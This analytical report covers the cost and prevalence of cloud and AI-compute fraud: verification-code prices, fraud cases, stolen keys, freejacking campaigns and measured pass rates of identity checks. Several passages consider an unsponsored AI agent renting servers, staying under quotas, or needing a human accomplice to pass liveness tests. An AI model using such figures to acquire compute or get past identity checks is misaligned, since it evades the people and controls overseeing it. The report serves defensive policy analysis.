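The latest prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks what it costs to receive a verification code for a fake account. The index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), its developers' paper in the journal *Science*. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives these averages, with the country figures covering the year to July 2025:

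| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

Jon Roozenbeek, one of the index's developers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post. Prices have changed little since 2013, when sellers advertised verifications for 10 to 25 cents each, about what they cost in the UK and the US in 2025. After inflation, the phone check in those two countries has probably become cheaper to pass, although the 2013 adverts may not have covered the same countries or platforms.

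The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. An identity check at the phone company can evidently make a later check at a website much more expensive to pass. But this helps only if the website takes the number's country into account. Someone who can use a number from any country will buy the cheapest, so strict rules in Japan do little to protect a platform that also accepts Russian numbers.

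These averages have the same weaknesses as the card shop's price list. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the index weights each price by the number of verifications on offer, so a large stock that nobody buys can pull the average down. Quality also varies between suppliers. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one big supplier's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If both charged the US average of 26 cents, even for failures, a working verification would cost $1.24 from the first and at most 29 cents from the second.

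Demand also affects prices. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because people running influence campaigns wanted local numbers. The researchers found no such link for platforms like Facebook, where a foreign account works just as well. Someone who didn't know about the election could mistake such a rise for the effect of a stricter control.

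Governments have tried to cut off the supply of phone numbers used to verify accounts. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian verifications. Sellers based in Russia still offered numbers from other countries, so the ban removed one of the cheapest sources but didn't end the trade. In April 2025 the UK passed a law against SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards to receive verification codes, but it hadn't taken effect when the Cambridge figures came out that December.

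A cloud sign-up such as AWS's requires a phone code and a payment card. The US average price of a code is 26 cents, while the median price of card-not-present data was $14.55 in 2018, about 56 times as much. The prices are years apart and neither accounts for failed attempts, but the gap is so wide that the card probably makes up most of the cost of a fraudulent sign-up.

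## Unpaid and stolen cloud computing

A criminal can open a new cloud account with a stolen card and a phone code, but its value depends on how much computing the provider lets the account use before anyone pays. Some criminals open accounts by fraud and never pay. Others take over a paying customer's account or buy access from someone who resells it.

### How a provider limits a new customer

The card check at sign-up shows that the bank will approve a small hold, but a month later the bank may still decline a bill for thousands of dollars. Providers therefore also set quotas, which cap how many machines of each type an account can run at once. New accounts typically get small quotas, often zero for graphics processors, the chips that run AI models and also mine some cryptocurrencies. Customers who want more have to ask, and the provider can consider their payment history and what they say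 they will use the machines for.

Most cloud companies bill in arrears, usually once a month, because customers' use changes from hour to hour and nobody knows the total in advance. Until the bill arrives, the customer is using computing on credit. Providers also monitor accounts for signs of abuse, such as a sudden jump in use, and may suspend an account before its bill is due. These controls combine in a simple formula:

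**largest possible unpaid bill = most the quota lets a customer use per day × days until the provider cuts off service**

Suppose a quota allows $100 of computing a day, and the provider bills after 30 days and waits 10 more days for payment before closing the account. A customer can then use $4,000 of computing without paying. If abuse monitoring closes the account after three days, the loss is $300. With a quota ten times as high and no detection, the loss is $40,000. These figures are illustrative, but even the smallest loss is about 20 times the $14.55 that card-not-present data cost in 2018.

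Charging in advance would prevent unpaid bills but not fraud, because criminals can prepay with stolen cards and use the computing before the chargeback arrives.

### Two men who didn't pay

Court cases against two men who mined cryptocurrency show how large unpaid cloud bills can get. Miners earn digital coins by using computers to do the calculations that verify transactions.

Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean also known as Matthew Ho, opened an AWS account in his own name in 2016. AWS barred him after a few months because he couldn't pay, according to the court report *Singaporean impersonated US game developer chairman to buy $7m of cloud services*. He came back on 3 November 2017 with the stolen identity and card of an American video game executive. Over the next 85 days he used about $5.2 million of computing. His monthly use grew quickly:

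| Period | Computing used on AWS |
|---|---|
| 3–30 November 2017 | about $0.1 million |
| December 2017 | $1.87 million |
| 1–27 January 2018 | $3.21 million |

The November figure is the total minus the other two, so it is rough. The charges for December failed, but Ho persuaded AWS to keep the service running. AWS suspended the account on 27 January, after several emails had failed to get payment. Closing the account at the end of December would have avoided about 60% of the loss. AWS therefore lost more by continuing to supply a customer whose payment had failed than it did because of the billing delay.

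Ho was briefly one of AWS's largest customers by volume, according to the US Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* (2019). The executive's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud, which would have made the account look more trustworthy. The Star (2022) reports that the executive got his money back and that Ho used the same identity to obtain about $250,000 of computing from Google.

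Ho also tried the scheme on AWS with another man's identity and got $21 of computing, about a 250,000th of what he obtained as the executive by similar means. The most likely reason is that the executive was already a large AWS customer, which the indictment alleges Ho exploited, according to Threatpost. The reports don't explain why the other account yielded so little, and Ho may have abandoned it. Still, the comparison suggests that a criminal can get far more computing with a stolen identity when the provider already trusts its owner.

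The Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* (2024) reports that Ho obtained a total of $5.4 million of computing and 1,468 units of the cryptocurrency Ether, of which he sold 203. Police arrested him in September 2019, about 20 months after AWS suspended the account. A Singapore court sentenced him to ten years in prison for these and other offences.

Charles O. Parks III, an American, got computing mostly through companies he ran. The US Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* describes how he defrauded two providers of more than $3.5 million worth of computing between January and August 2021 and used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison, ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a car, and left restitution to be decided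 later.

Parks also got providers to give him higher levels of service and let him pay later, according to the US Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). The higher levels included graphics processors, SecurityWeek reports.

Suspending Parks's accounts barely slowed him down. Reddick reports in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* that Parks allegedly opened five accounts at one of the companies. Twice, he was using a new account within a day of the company suspending the old one for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". If the five accounts ran one after another for the full eight months, each lasted about seven weeks on average, so a one-day gap between accounts would lose him about 2% of the available time. The suspensions would have hindered him much more if the company had recognised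 the next account as his, or had made him start again with a small quota.

### What the computing was worth to them

Parks mined about 28 cents of cryptocurrency for each dollar of computing he took. Prosecutors valued Ho's Ether at $0.6 million to $1.6 million (converted from Singapore dollars), or 11 to 29 cents per dollar of computing. The true figure is lower because only part of the Ether came from the cloud accounts. Anyone who paid for the computing would have lost money mining at these rates, so the mining was worthwhile only because of the fraud.

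The amount a provider loses therefore overstates what a miner gains. The gap may be smaller for an AI agent that needs the computing to run itself, since it wouldn't have to turn it into coins. One developer reported that running a cheap model cost a dollar an hour. At that rate, $3.5 million would run about 400 agents for a year, though this only gives a sense of scale because it compares two different kinds of cost.

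These two cases can't show how often fraudulent sign-ups succeed, because prosecutors tend to pursue large losses. The account that closed after $21 of use is in the records only because the same man took $5.2 million elsewhere. The cases do show how much a provider can lose when its staff relax the limits.

### Stolen accounts and keys

A criminal can avoid the sign-up checks by taking over an account that already passed them. Often the criminal needs only an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a service at the key owner's expense. With a stolen key or password, the criminal also gets whatever quotas and payment history the customer has built up.

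Criminals can exploit stolen cloud credentials quickly. In a campaign that began in November 2025, criminals using customers' stolen credentials had cryptocurrency mining software running within ten minutes of getting in, according to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*. They first checked how many machines each victim's quotas allowed and then used up the quotas, so the quotas determined the size of the theft. A monthly bill would arrive too late to stop such an attack, so only quotas and monitoring can contain it.

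Some limits are far above what the customer normally uses. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a small Mexican company that usually spent about $180 a month on Google's AI models. In roughly two days in February 2026, someone used its stolen key to run up a bill of $82,314. The figures are the developers' own, but if they are right, the company's small past bills did little to limit how much the thief could spend.

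In March 2026, thieves stole a key from the AI research organisation METR and used about $600,000 of AI model credits over three weeks (METR, 2026). The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so the sum is the credits' value, not METR's loss.

METR's staff run large tests of AI models, so they were accustomed to heavy use and frequent errors. Their dashboard also didn't show all users when the service was rejecting requests that exceeded its rate limits. Because METR wasn't paying, no budget was running out, and there was no way to put a spending limit on the key. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible, but an alert is weaker than a limit because somebody has to read it and act.

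The stolen keys produced less than the fraudulent accounts in total, but about as much per day:

| Case | How they got the computing | Value | Duration | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, AWS only | Account opened by fraud | $5.2 million | 85 days | $61,000 |
| Parks, two providers | Accounts opened by fraud | more than $3.5 million | about 8 months | $14,000 |
| METR | Stolen key | $600,000 | 3 weeks | $29,000 |
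| Mexican developers | Stolen key | $82,000 | 2 days | $41,000 |

These four cases made the news, so they are not a fair sample. Among them, duration varied by a factor of more than 100, while daily use varied by a factor of about four. Noticing the theft sooner would have saved more than anything else, and both METR and AWS had reason to notice earlier than they did.

The provider is left with the unpaid bill when a criminal opens an account by fraud, but it can charge the customer when a criminal steals that customer's key. Google had not reduced the Mexican company's bill when Tech Newsday reported the case. Providers therefore have a weaker financial reason to guard existing accounts than new ones, although they may still lose the customers they charge.

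### Buying access from a reseller

Many honest companies rent computing in bulk and resell it, often with extra services. The cloud provider knows the reseller but may know nothing about the reseller's customers. If a reseller spends $1,000 getting past a provider's checks and serves 500 criminals, that works out to $2 per criminal.

The best-known recent example is Funnull, a company based in the Philippines. In May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned it for buying internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and selling them to criminals, who used them to host fake investment websites. The Treasury linked Funnull to more than $200 million in losses reported by US victims. Earlier that year, Amazon had said that Funnull got its AWS accounts through fraud and never paid for them. So resale is partly a way for many criminals to benefit from a few fraudulent sign-ups.

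The $200 million is what the scams took, so it doesn't show how much computing Funnull sold or what it charged. Without Funnull's prices, the cost of buying from a reseller can't be compared with the cost of opening an account by fraud. But the case does show enough demand to support a business, which suggests that many criminals would rather pay someone else than face the providers' checks themselves.

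### Do the checks stop criminals or move them?

No public source counts all three kinds of abuse, so nobody can say which one criminals use most. The providers' threat reports cover attacks on existing customers but not fraudulent sign-ups. Even for existing accounts, it is hard to tell whether closing one way in reduces the number of attacks.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* found that weak or missing credentials were the most common way in during the first half of 2025. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) shows a sharp change in the second half:

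| Way into a customer's account | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or missing credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Wrong settings | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Exposed interfaces | 11.8% | 4.9% |
| Flaws in software the customer runs | 2.9% | 44.5% |

Google suggests that its better protection of credentials may have closed the easy ways in and pushed attackers towards more difficult ones. If so, the controls still helped by making attacks harder, even though criminals switched methods.

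The percentages fit another explanation equally well. Suppose there were 100 incidents in the first half of the year, 47 of them through credentials, and another 47 through credentials in the second half. If those made up 27.2% of the second-half total, there were about 173 incidents in that half, including 77 through software flaws. Attackers would then have stolen just as many credentials as before and also found a new way in. Google's report gives shares without totals, so we can't rule this out. Researchers disclosed serious flaws in widely used software late in 2025, and criminals were mining cryptocurrency through one of them within about 48 hours. New flaws could therefore account for much of the rise.

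Whether attackers appear to rely on stolen credentials or to have moved away from them also depends on the choice of data. In the same report, Google's incident response teams found identity problems behind 83% of the cases they handled across major cloud and online software services, and software flaws behind only 2%. Companies had called in specialists for these cases, most of which were data thefts.

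A preference for stolen accounts also wouldn't prove that identity checks at sign-up work, because small quotas on new accounts could explain it. Suppose a new account allows $100 of computing a day and lasts five days, while a stolen one allows $5,000 a day and lasts two. The new account yields $500 and the stolen one $10,000, so a criminal would need 20 new accounts to match one stolen account. The stolen account could be the better choice even if signing up were free and anonymous.

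The cases above fit this explanation. Ho and Parks both got through sign-up more than once, and both made most of their money after providers had relaxed their limits. Small quotas for new customers probably limit losses more than the sign-up check does. They would do less against an AI agent that needs only one cheap server, because it could stay below the quota. An account with a $100 daily limit is nearly useless to someone mining on Ho's scale but would cover an agent that costs $24 a day. Free trials have even smaller limits, and criminals mine on those too.

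A provider could settle much of this from its own records by counting fraudulent sign-ups and stolen accounts in the same way, adding up the computing each used, and comparing the totals before and after tightening a control. If stricter sign-up checks cut the computing lost to fraudulent accounts by $1 million but losses through stolen accounts rose by $800,000, the net saving would be $200,000.

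### Rules on identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks must identify their customers, and to keep records of details such as names, addresses and means of payment. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had to do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

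The department took comments on the proposed rule until the end of April 2024. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one in January 2025, but the other, from 2021, remained in force. The department had not issued a final rule by the middle of 2025, so the gap that Egan and Heim noted in 2023 was still open.

The proposed rule would probably have helped most with resellers like Funnull, because a provider would have had to make sure that a foreign reseller was checking its own customers. It would not have covered Parks, who is American. Ho is a foreigner, but he posed as an American with genuine details and gave AWS forged documents when it asked for them, so a provider that believed him would have treated him as a US customer. The rule would have made no difference to METR or the Mexican developers, because in both cases the account's owner was genuine.

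Egan and Heim's scheme would cover both American and foreign customers, but only above a very high computing threshold. Providers would use the chip-hours they bill to work out how many calculations each customer had run in total. The government would revise the threshold as AI training becomes more efficient. Providers would also have to look for fraud, keep records and report customers who fit a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim recommend that providers work together to stop customers from staying below the threshold by dividing work between several companies.

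The scheme would have missed both men at a threshold of around $50 million of computing, because Ho used about a ninth of that and Parks about a fourteenth. The scheme is meant to find people training the most powerful AI models, and Egan and Heim say it does not cover computing used to run models after training. It would therefore not cover an unsponsored agent on rented servers, which would be running a model that someone else had already trained.

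## Cryptocurrency mining on free cloud accounts

Many cloud companies give new customers a small amount of free computing. They check free users lightly because they want people to try the service and expect the allowance to be too small to be worth stealing. Some criminals have got around the small allowance by opening many accounts and mining cryptocurrency on all of them, which security researchers call freejacking.

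Miners often targeted build services, which automatically compile and test a developer's software whenever the code changes. These services have to run whatever program the developer supplies, and heavy computing on them looks normal. *Robbery on DevOps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found 1,974 cases of mining on build services between 2014 and 2021. The miners used 607 accounts on GitHub, where developers store and share code, and together made more than $20,000 a month.

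### The PurpleUrchin campaign

The best-documented campaign is PurpleUrchin, which the security company Sysdig exposed in October 2022. Sysdig's report, *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022), describes more than 30 accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku, a company that hosts small applications, and 900 on Buddy, a build service.

By January 2023 the known total had grown to more than 130,000 accounts, of which 100,723 were on Heroku, according to *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, another security company. Unit 42 had analyzed more than 250 gigabytes of the group's data and logs, which probably explains much of the increase. Dark Reading's *PurpleUrchin Gang Embraces DevOps in Massive Cloud Malware Campaign* gives a total of 180,000 for the same research,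 without explaining the difference.

Unit 42 attributes the campaign to a South African group and traces its activity back to August 2019. William Gamazo, one of the researchers, told Dark Reading that the group wasn't very sophisticated but was very effective. The Hacker News (2023) gives Unit 42's monthly counts of the GitHub accounts, from which the daily averages follow:

| Month in 2022 | GitHub accounts opened | Average per day |
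|---|---|---|
| September | 3 | 0.1 |
| October | 1,652 | 53 |
| November | 20,725 | 691 |

At its peak in November, the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute, which would be 4,320 to 7,200 a day. Unit 42 found 20,725 accounts opened that month, or about 690 a day. Extending the peak rate over the whole month would give six to ten times as many, so the group probably worked in bursts or for a few hours a day. Unit 42 warns that its count is incomplete, so the true average may have been higher.

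Most of this growth came after Sysdig had published its findings, so being exposed didn't slow the group down straight away.

These counts don't give a pass rate. GitHub made applicants solve a CAPTCHA and enter a code sent by email. Unit 42 infers from the number of accounts that the group's method of solving the CAPTCHA worked very well, but it didn't test the method or count failed attempts. Like the sellers of fake Twitter accounts, the group could have failed most of its attempts and still opened thousands of accounts.

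### How long the accounts lasted

At 690 new accounts a day, Little's law gives:

| Average lifetime | Accounts held at one time |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 690 |
| 2 days | 1,380 |
| 7 days | 4,830 |
| 30 days | 20,700 |

Neither Sysdig nor Unit 42 published account lifetimes, so the number of accounts the group held at a time is unknown. The closest evidence is Morin's observation that the group created and used its GitHub repositories (project folders) within one or two days. Some then disappeared, and Sysdig couldn't tell whether GitHub had removed them or the group had deleted them after using up the free allowance. If the accounts lasted as long as the repositories, the group would have held 690 to 1,380 at a time. The longest mining case Li and colleagues found lasted 33 months, but it is a poor guide to the average.

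The free allowance may have limited the group more than account closures did. Morin puts it at 2,000 minutes a month, or about 33 hours. An account that mines nonstop uses this up in about a day and a half, or sooner if it runs several jobs at once. If GitHub closed the account on the third day, it would save only the following months' allowances. To halve the computing lost, GitHub would have to close accounts after about 17 hours of mining on average. At 690 accounts a day and 33 hours each, the group could use up to 23,000 hours of computing a day, equivalent to about 960 machines running around the clock.

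### Why such a poor yield was enough

Morin estimated that the group would need several thousand free accounts to earn $137, and that those accounts would use about $103,000 of GitHub's computing. The group would earn about 0.13 cents per dollar of computing, roughly 1/200 of the 28 cents per dollar that Charles Parks earned on his unpaid cloud accounts.

Both figures are estimates. The $103,000 is what a customer would pay for the same work on the cheapest suitable machine, and GitHub's own costs were presumably lower. The $137 appears to be the value of one coin of Monero, a popular cryptocurrency, but the group was mining obscure coins that Morin describes as barely profitable.

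Morin values a free GitHub account at $15 a month, so $103,000 corresponds to nearly 6,900 accounts earning about 2 cents each. At that rate, all 130,000 accounts would have earned around $2,600 if each had used one month's allowance. The group's real income is unknown. Unit 42 found more than 40 cryptocurrency wallets but published no total.

The group had no reason to care about the waste, because the providers paid for the computing. What mattered to the group was its own cost:

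**profit per account = free hours used × income per hour − cost per usable account**

At about 0.06 cents an hour, the account earns 2 cents in 33 hours. Once the group had automated its sign-ups, another account probably cost less than that, and the tiny profits added up without much further work. But a phone check would have eliminated the profit. A US verification code cost an average of 26 cents in 2025, which is 13 times what the account earned, and even a Russian code cost four times the account's earnings.

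Other miners earned more. Chen, in *Crypto miners are killing free CI*, estimated in 2021 that each copy of one miner's program on a build service called Shippable made $2.50 a month. The miner appeared to live in Vietnam, where Chen estimated that 60 simultaneous copies would match a full-time income. If each copy ran all month, it earned about 0.34 cents an hour, nearly six times the PurpleUrchin estimate, and ran for 22 times as long. At that rate, the miner could have recovered the 26-cent cost of a phone code in about three days. The same phone check would therefore stop mining on a service that allows 33 hours a month but barely affect it on one that lets a program run all month.

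Morin suggests that money might not have been the group's only aim. It may have been practising before moving on to more valuable coins, or trying to supply most of the computing power behind a small currency, which would let it approve false transactions. Sysdig found no proof of either, and the low cost of the accounts is enough to explain the campaign.

The group also opened paid accounts with fake or possibly stolen cards and left the bills unpaid. One of the largest balances Unit 42 found was $190, though it suspects that others were much larger. At PurpleUrchin's estimated yield on GitHub, $190 of computing would produce about 25 cents of cryptocurrency, far less than the $14.55 that stolen card details cost in 2018. If the yield on paid accounts was similar, the group must have paid almost nothing for its cards or used the same card many times.

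### How the providers responded

Providers had been tightening their free plans for two years before Sysdig found PurpleUrchin. Chen describes the first cuts, GitLab (2021) announced the card check for its build service, and Aqua Security's *The New Octocat Coin* lists several other measures.

| Provider | When | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | September 2020 | Restricted free use of its build service |
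| Travis CI | about November 2020 | Restricted free use, citing "significant abuse" |
| GitHub | April 2021 | Required approval before a first-time contributor's jobs run on someone else's project |
| GitLab | May 2021 | Required a payment card from new free users |
| GitLab | July 2021 | Limited free computing on new public projects to 50,000 minutes |
| Azure DevOps (Microsoft) | by 2022 | Stopped offering free computing |
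| Heroku | November 2022 | Began shutting down its free plans |

GitLab checked cards by placing a $1 hold that it never collected. Even GitLab's 50,000 free minutes would earn a miner only about 50 cents at PurpleUrchin's rate, so a miner who bought a card at the 2018 price would have to open about 30 accounts with it to break even. The check should therefore have deterred most miners, provided GitLab limited how often a card could be used. However, GitLab exempted everyone who had joined before 17 May 2021, and it called the measure imperfect.

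There seem to be no public counts of abuse before and after any of these changes. Wayne Haber, GitLab's director of engineering, told The Daily Swig, a security news site, that abuse rose and fell with providers' countermeasures and with the price of cryptocurrency. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore be unreliable, because abuse might have dropped without the new check if coin prices were falling.

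Evidence from individual campaigns suggests that miners moved to whatever was still free. Aqua Security found that some miners were still getting past the restrictions. GitHub's 2021 change didn't affect PurpleUrchin, which ran its jobs in its own repositories. The group's GitHub sign-ups rose more than twelvefold in November 2022, the month Heroku began closing its free plans. The group may have been replacing its Heroku accounts, though it could also have improved its automation.

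In 2023 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, described how miners got into Google's AI platform through free online courses and started dozens of machines per fake account. Limiting machines per account would have raised those miners' costs without affecting most students.

Li and colleagues proposed a defence that instead reduces what a miner earns per hour. Miners have to finish a series of calculations on time to get paid, so the system adds small delays throughout each job. In their tests, the delays made mining unprofitable, while 94.3% of ordinary jobs ran less than 10% slower. A provider could use this defence without asking honest customers for a card, but it would do little against someone who wanted the computing for work without tight deadlines.

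### What the changes cost honest users

Heroku said it ended its free plans because its staff were spending an "extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse. Morin estimates that each free account costs providers other than GitHub $7 to $10 a month, so PurpleUrchin's 100,723 Heroku accounts could have used $0.7 million to $1 million of computing if each had run for a month. But Salesforce, which owns Heroku, gave no details of the abuse, according to TechTarget's *Heroku to end free tiers, creating platform void for devs*. An analyst quoted there saw the decision as part of a shift towards large business customers, so fraud may not have been the only reason.

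Heroku's cheapest hosting now cost $7 a month, 350 times what a free GitHub account earned PurpleUrchin. That price should keep such miners out, but $84 a year is also a lot for a student with a practice project. Educators and students had used the free plan for many years, according to RedMonk's *The End of Heroku's Free Tier* (2022). Heroku promised a programme for students and nonprofits, and credits for some open-source projects.

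Requiring a credit card excludes honest users who can't get one. In *Preventing Crypto Mining abuse on SaaS*, a GitLab forum discussion, one user describes teaching people in "economically unstable countries" to code. The learners had no credit cards and apparently could no longer publish their practice websites on GitLab. New users without a card could still run jobs on their own computers, but that is less useful to a beginner. Nobody seems to have counted how many honest users such rules turned away, so we can't say whether the rules did more good than harm.

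### Reselling free AI access

Criminals now have a more profitable use for free computing than mining cryptocurrency. *Cloud Abuse at Scale* (Hernández, 2025) describes a coordinated effort over the previous year to exploit cloud companies' free plans, especially those with graphics processors or machine-learning tools, and resell the results on underground markets.

Okta's *Free tokens for sale* (2026) examines a service that sells access to commercial AI models for 5% to 15% of the official price. Its operators say they pay for the models with the bonus credits that come with cloud accounts. AWS was offering new customers $100 in credits in July 2026, so one account could bring in $5 to $15, or 250 to 750 times the 2 cents from a PurpleUrchin account. That is far more than the 26 cents for a phone code, and it might almost cover the 2018 price of a stolen card. Okta thinks the accounts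 probably came from fraudulent sign-ups but hasn't confirmed this. The service had 881 users, and its operators may exaggerate how it works to attract more.

Fraudulent sign-ups for free AI trials also appear to be rising quickly. *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* (Lin and Wang) reports that the payment company Stripe detected 6.2 times more abusive trials from November 2025 to February 2026. In two months, its software blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies, preventing an estimated $4.4 million of losses, or $8 a trial. Stripe, which sells the software, counts ordinary customers who break a trial's terms, for example by signing up repeatedly, so many of the blocked trials probably didn't involve professional criminals. Stripe claims 90% accuracy. If that means one in ten blocked trials was legitimate, the software wrongly blocked about 55,000.

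Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts at an AI video company between June 2023 and July 2026, but doesn't report how many succeeded.

In July 2026, GitHub also began holding malicious-looking jobs in public repositories until someone with write access approves them (GitHub, 2026). Miners who own the repository could approve their own jobs, though doing so for thousands of accounts would take extra work. Anthropic, which makes some of the AI models that the reseller offers, went further in April 2026 and said it would require some new customers to show a government identity document and take a live selfie.

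## Identity checks, synthetic identities and forged documents

Anthropic began asking some new customers for an identity document and a live selfie, which are the core of a remote identity check. Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges run a similar check, which is about the strictest a business can make without meeting the customer. There are published pass rates for these checks, unlike for card fraud, because testers can present fake documents themselves and count how many get through.

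### What each part of the check proves

The US government's standard for these checks is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for federal agencies and the companies that check identities for them. A typical remote check has four parts:

| Part | What it shows when it works | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Match against records | Someone with this name, birth date and government number is on file | The records contain only real people |
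| Document image | The card looks genuine and its details agree with each other | The camera is looking at a real card |
| Selfie match | The applicant looks like the photo on the card | The photo shows the card's rightful owner |
| Liveness test | A living person is in front of the camera | The pictures really come from that camera |

The records can come from a driving licence authority, the Social Security Administration or a commercial database. NIST also requires a search of death records. But a match shows only that the details belong to somebody, and data breaches have exposed a great many people's details. NIST forbids providers from treating correct answers to personal questions as proof that applicants are who they claim to be.

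Document-checking software looks for signs of tampering and compares the printed text with the barcode or other machine-readable data. Unlike a photo of an ordinary driving licence, a passport chip carries the issuing government's digital signature. This gives much stronger protection, because a forger can't reproduce the signature by making a better-looking passport.

The selfie match and the liveness test depend on the document check. A forger who puts their own photo on a fake card can pass both, so only the document check and the records can expose the fraud. An AI agent has no face, so it would also have to fool the liveness test or find a person to take it. At NIST's highest level of assurance, the applicant must meet a trained staff member in person, which an agent could not do without a human accomplice.

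None of the four parts shows who will control the account the next day. A real person can pass the checks honestly and then hand the account to a criminal.

### False accepts and false rejects

A check can let a fake through, which is a false accept, or turn away a genuine applicant, which is a false reject. The false accept rate is the share of fakes that the check accepts, so it is the criminal's pass rate for that part of the check.

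NIST sets these limits:

| Part | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Automated document check | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Selfie match | 1 in 10,000 or less | 1 in 100 or less |
| Liveness test | under 7% | no limit in the same requirement |

NIST's limits on document-check errors are loose. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them use forged documents. A check that just meets the limits would accept 10 forgeries and reject 990 genuine applicants, so about 92% of the people it turned away would be honest. A business can't refuse them all, so NIST wants providers to offer some of them another route, such as review by trained staff who can consider additional evidence. Fraudsters can try that route too, and the published error rates don't cover it.

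An identity check can miss attacks or wrongly flag genuine people, and a provider can usually reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, measured this trade-off for NIST by running 82 liveness algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images and videos of attacks and 21,000 of genuine people. On the hardest type of impersonation, the best algorithm missed 13% of attacks when it was allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of genuine people. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the best algorithm had to flag 20% of genuine people.

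The algorithms did even worse against people who wanted to avoid being recognised, for example because they already had an account under another name. On the hardest type of attack in that test, the best algorithm missed 62% of attacks when limited to 1% false alarms. These results are three years old, and the test excluded systems that ask the user to move or that use special cameras. However, the developers could have prepared for every attack, since all were publicly known.

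### What the latest US tests found

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial systems in 2025 at a site in Maryland. It anonymised the vendors, although some later identified themselves.

The document checks did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports on seven systems, which examined Maryland and California cards and fakes supplied through a DHS investigations lab. Five of the seven accepted too many fakes, and four rejected too many genuine cards. Biometric Update gives detailed rates for only some of the systems. The vendor Microblink gives the figures for the best one in Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*. The last column uses the illustrative cost of $2 an attempt from earlier:

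| System | Fakes accepted | Genuine cards rejected | Cost per accepted fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% | $227 |
| System 3 | just under 5.7% | not reported | about $35 |
| System 4 | more than 10% | more than 97% | under $20 |
| System 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% | $14 |

System 4 was more than three times as likely to accept a fake card as a genuine one. Among the other systems, a forger would need about 16 times as many attempts against Microblink's as against System 5, so the choice of vendor matters a lot. A criminal who can apply to many businesses will end up with accounts mostly at the ones with weak checks.

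Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes an earlier DHS document test that used 12 systems, 1,000 genuine cards and 1,000 fakes. DHS didn't release detailed results, so it is hard to tell whether document checks have improved.

Selfie matching was much better. DHS tested 16 systems on 1,632 volunteers with three smartphone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met all of DHS's minimum requirements and five met its stricter goals, as Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports. However, criminals don't choose identities at random, and the median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the real owner. At that ratio, a system that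 wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 random impostors would match about 1 in 900 similar ones. Only seven systems had acceptable error rates against similar impostors.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports mixed results from DHS tests of six active liveness systems, which ask the user to do something, and 12 passive ones, which only analyse the pictures. Eight of the passive systems were good enough at accepting genuine users, but only one was good enough at stopping attacks, probably because vendors had set their systems to avoid annoying customers. The successful passive system missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected under 0.5% of genuine users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, and another missed 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users.

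### From error rates to a criminal's chances

A criminal has to pass every part of the check in the same application. At NIST's limits, a criminal has a 10% chance of beating the document check and a 7% chance of beating the liveness test, so the chance of beating both is 0.7%. At $2 an attempt, an accepted application then costs $286 on average. A criminal who shows their own face has to beat only the document check, which lowers the average cost to $20. The liveness test therefore protects far better against software than against a person showing their own face.

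Multiplying the rates is valid only if passing one part doesn't make passing the other more likely. That is doubtful, because someone skilled enough to make a convincing document may also be good at faking a face.

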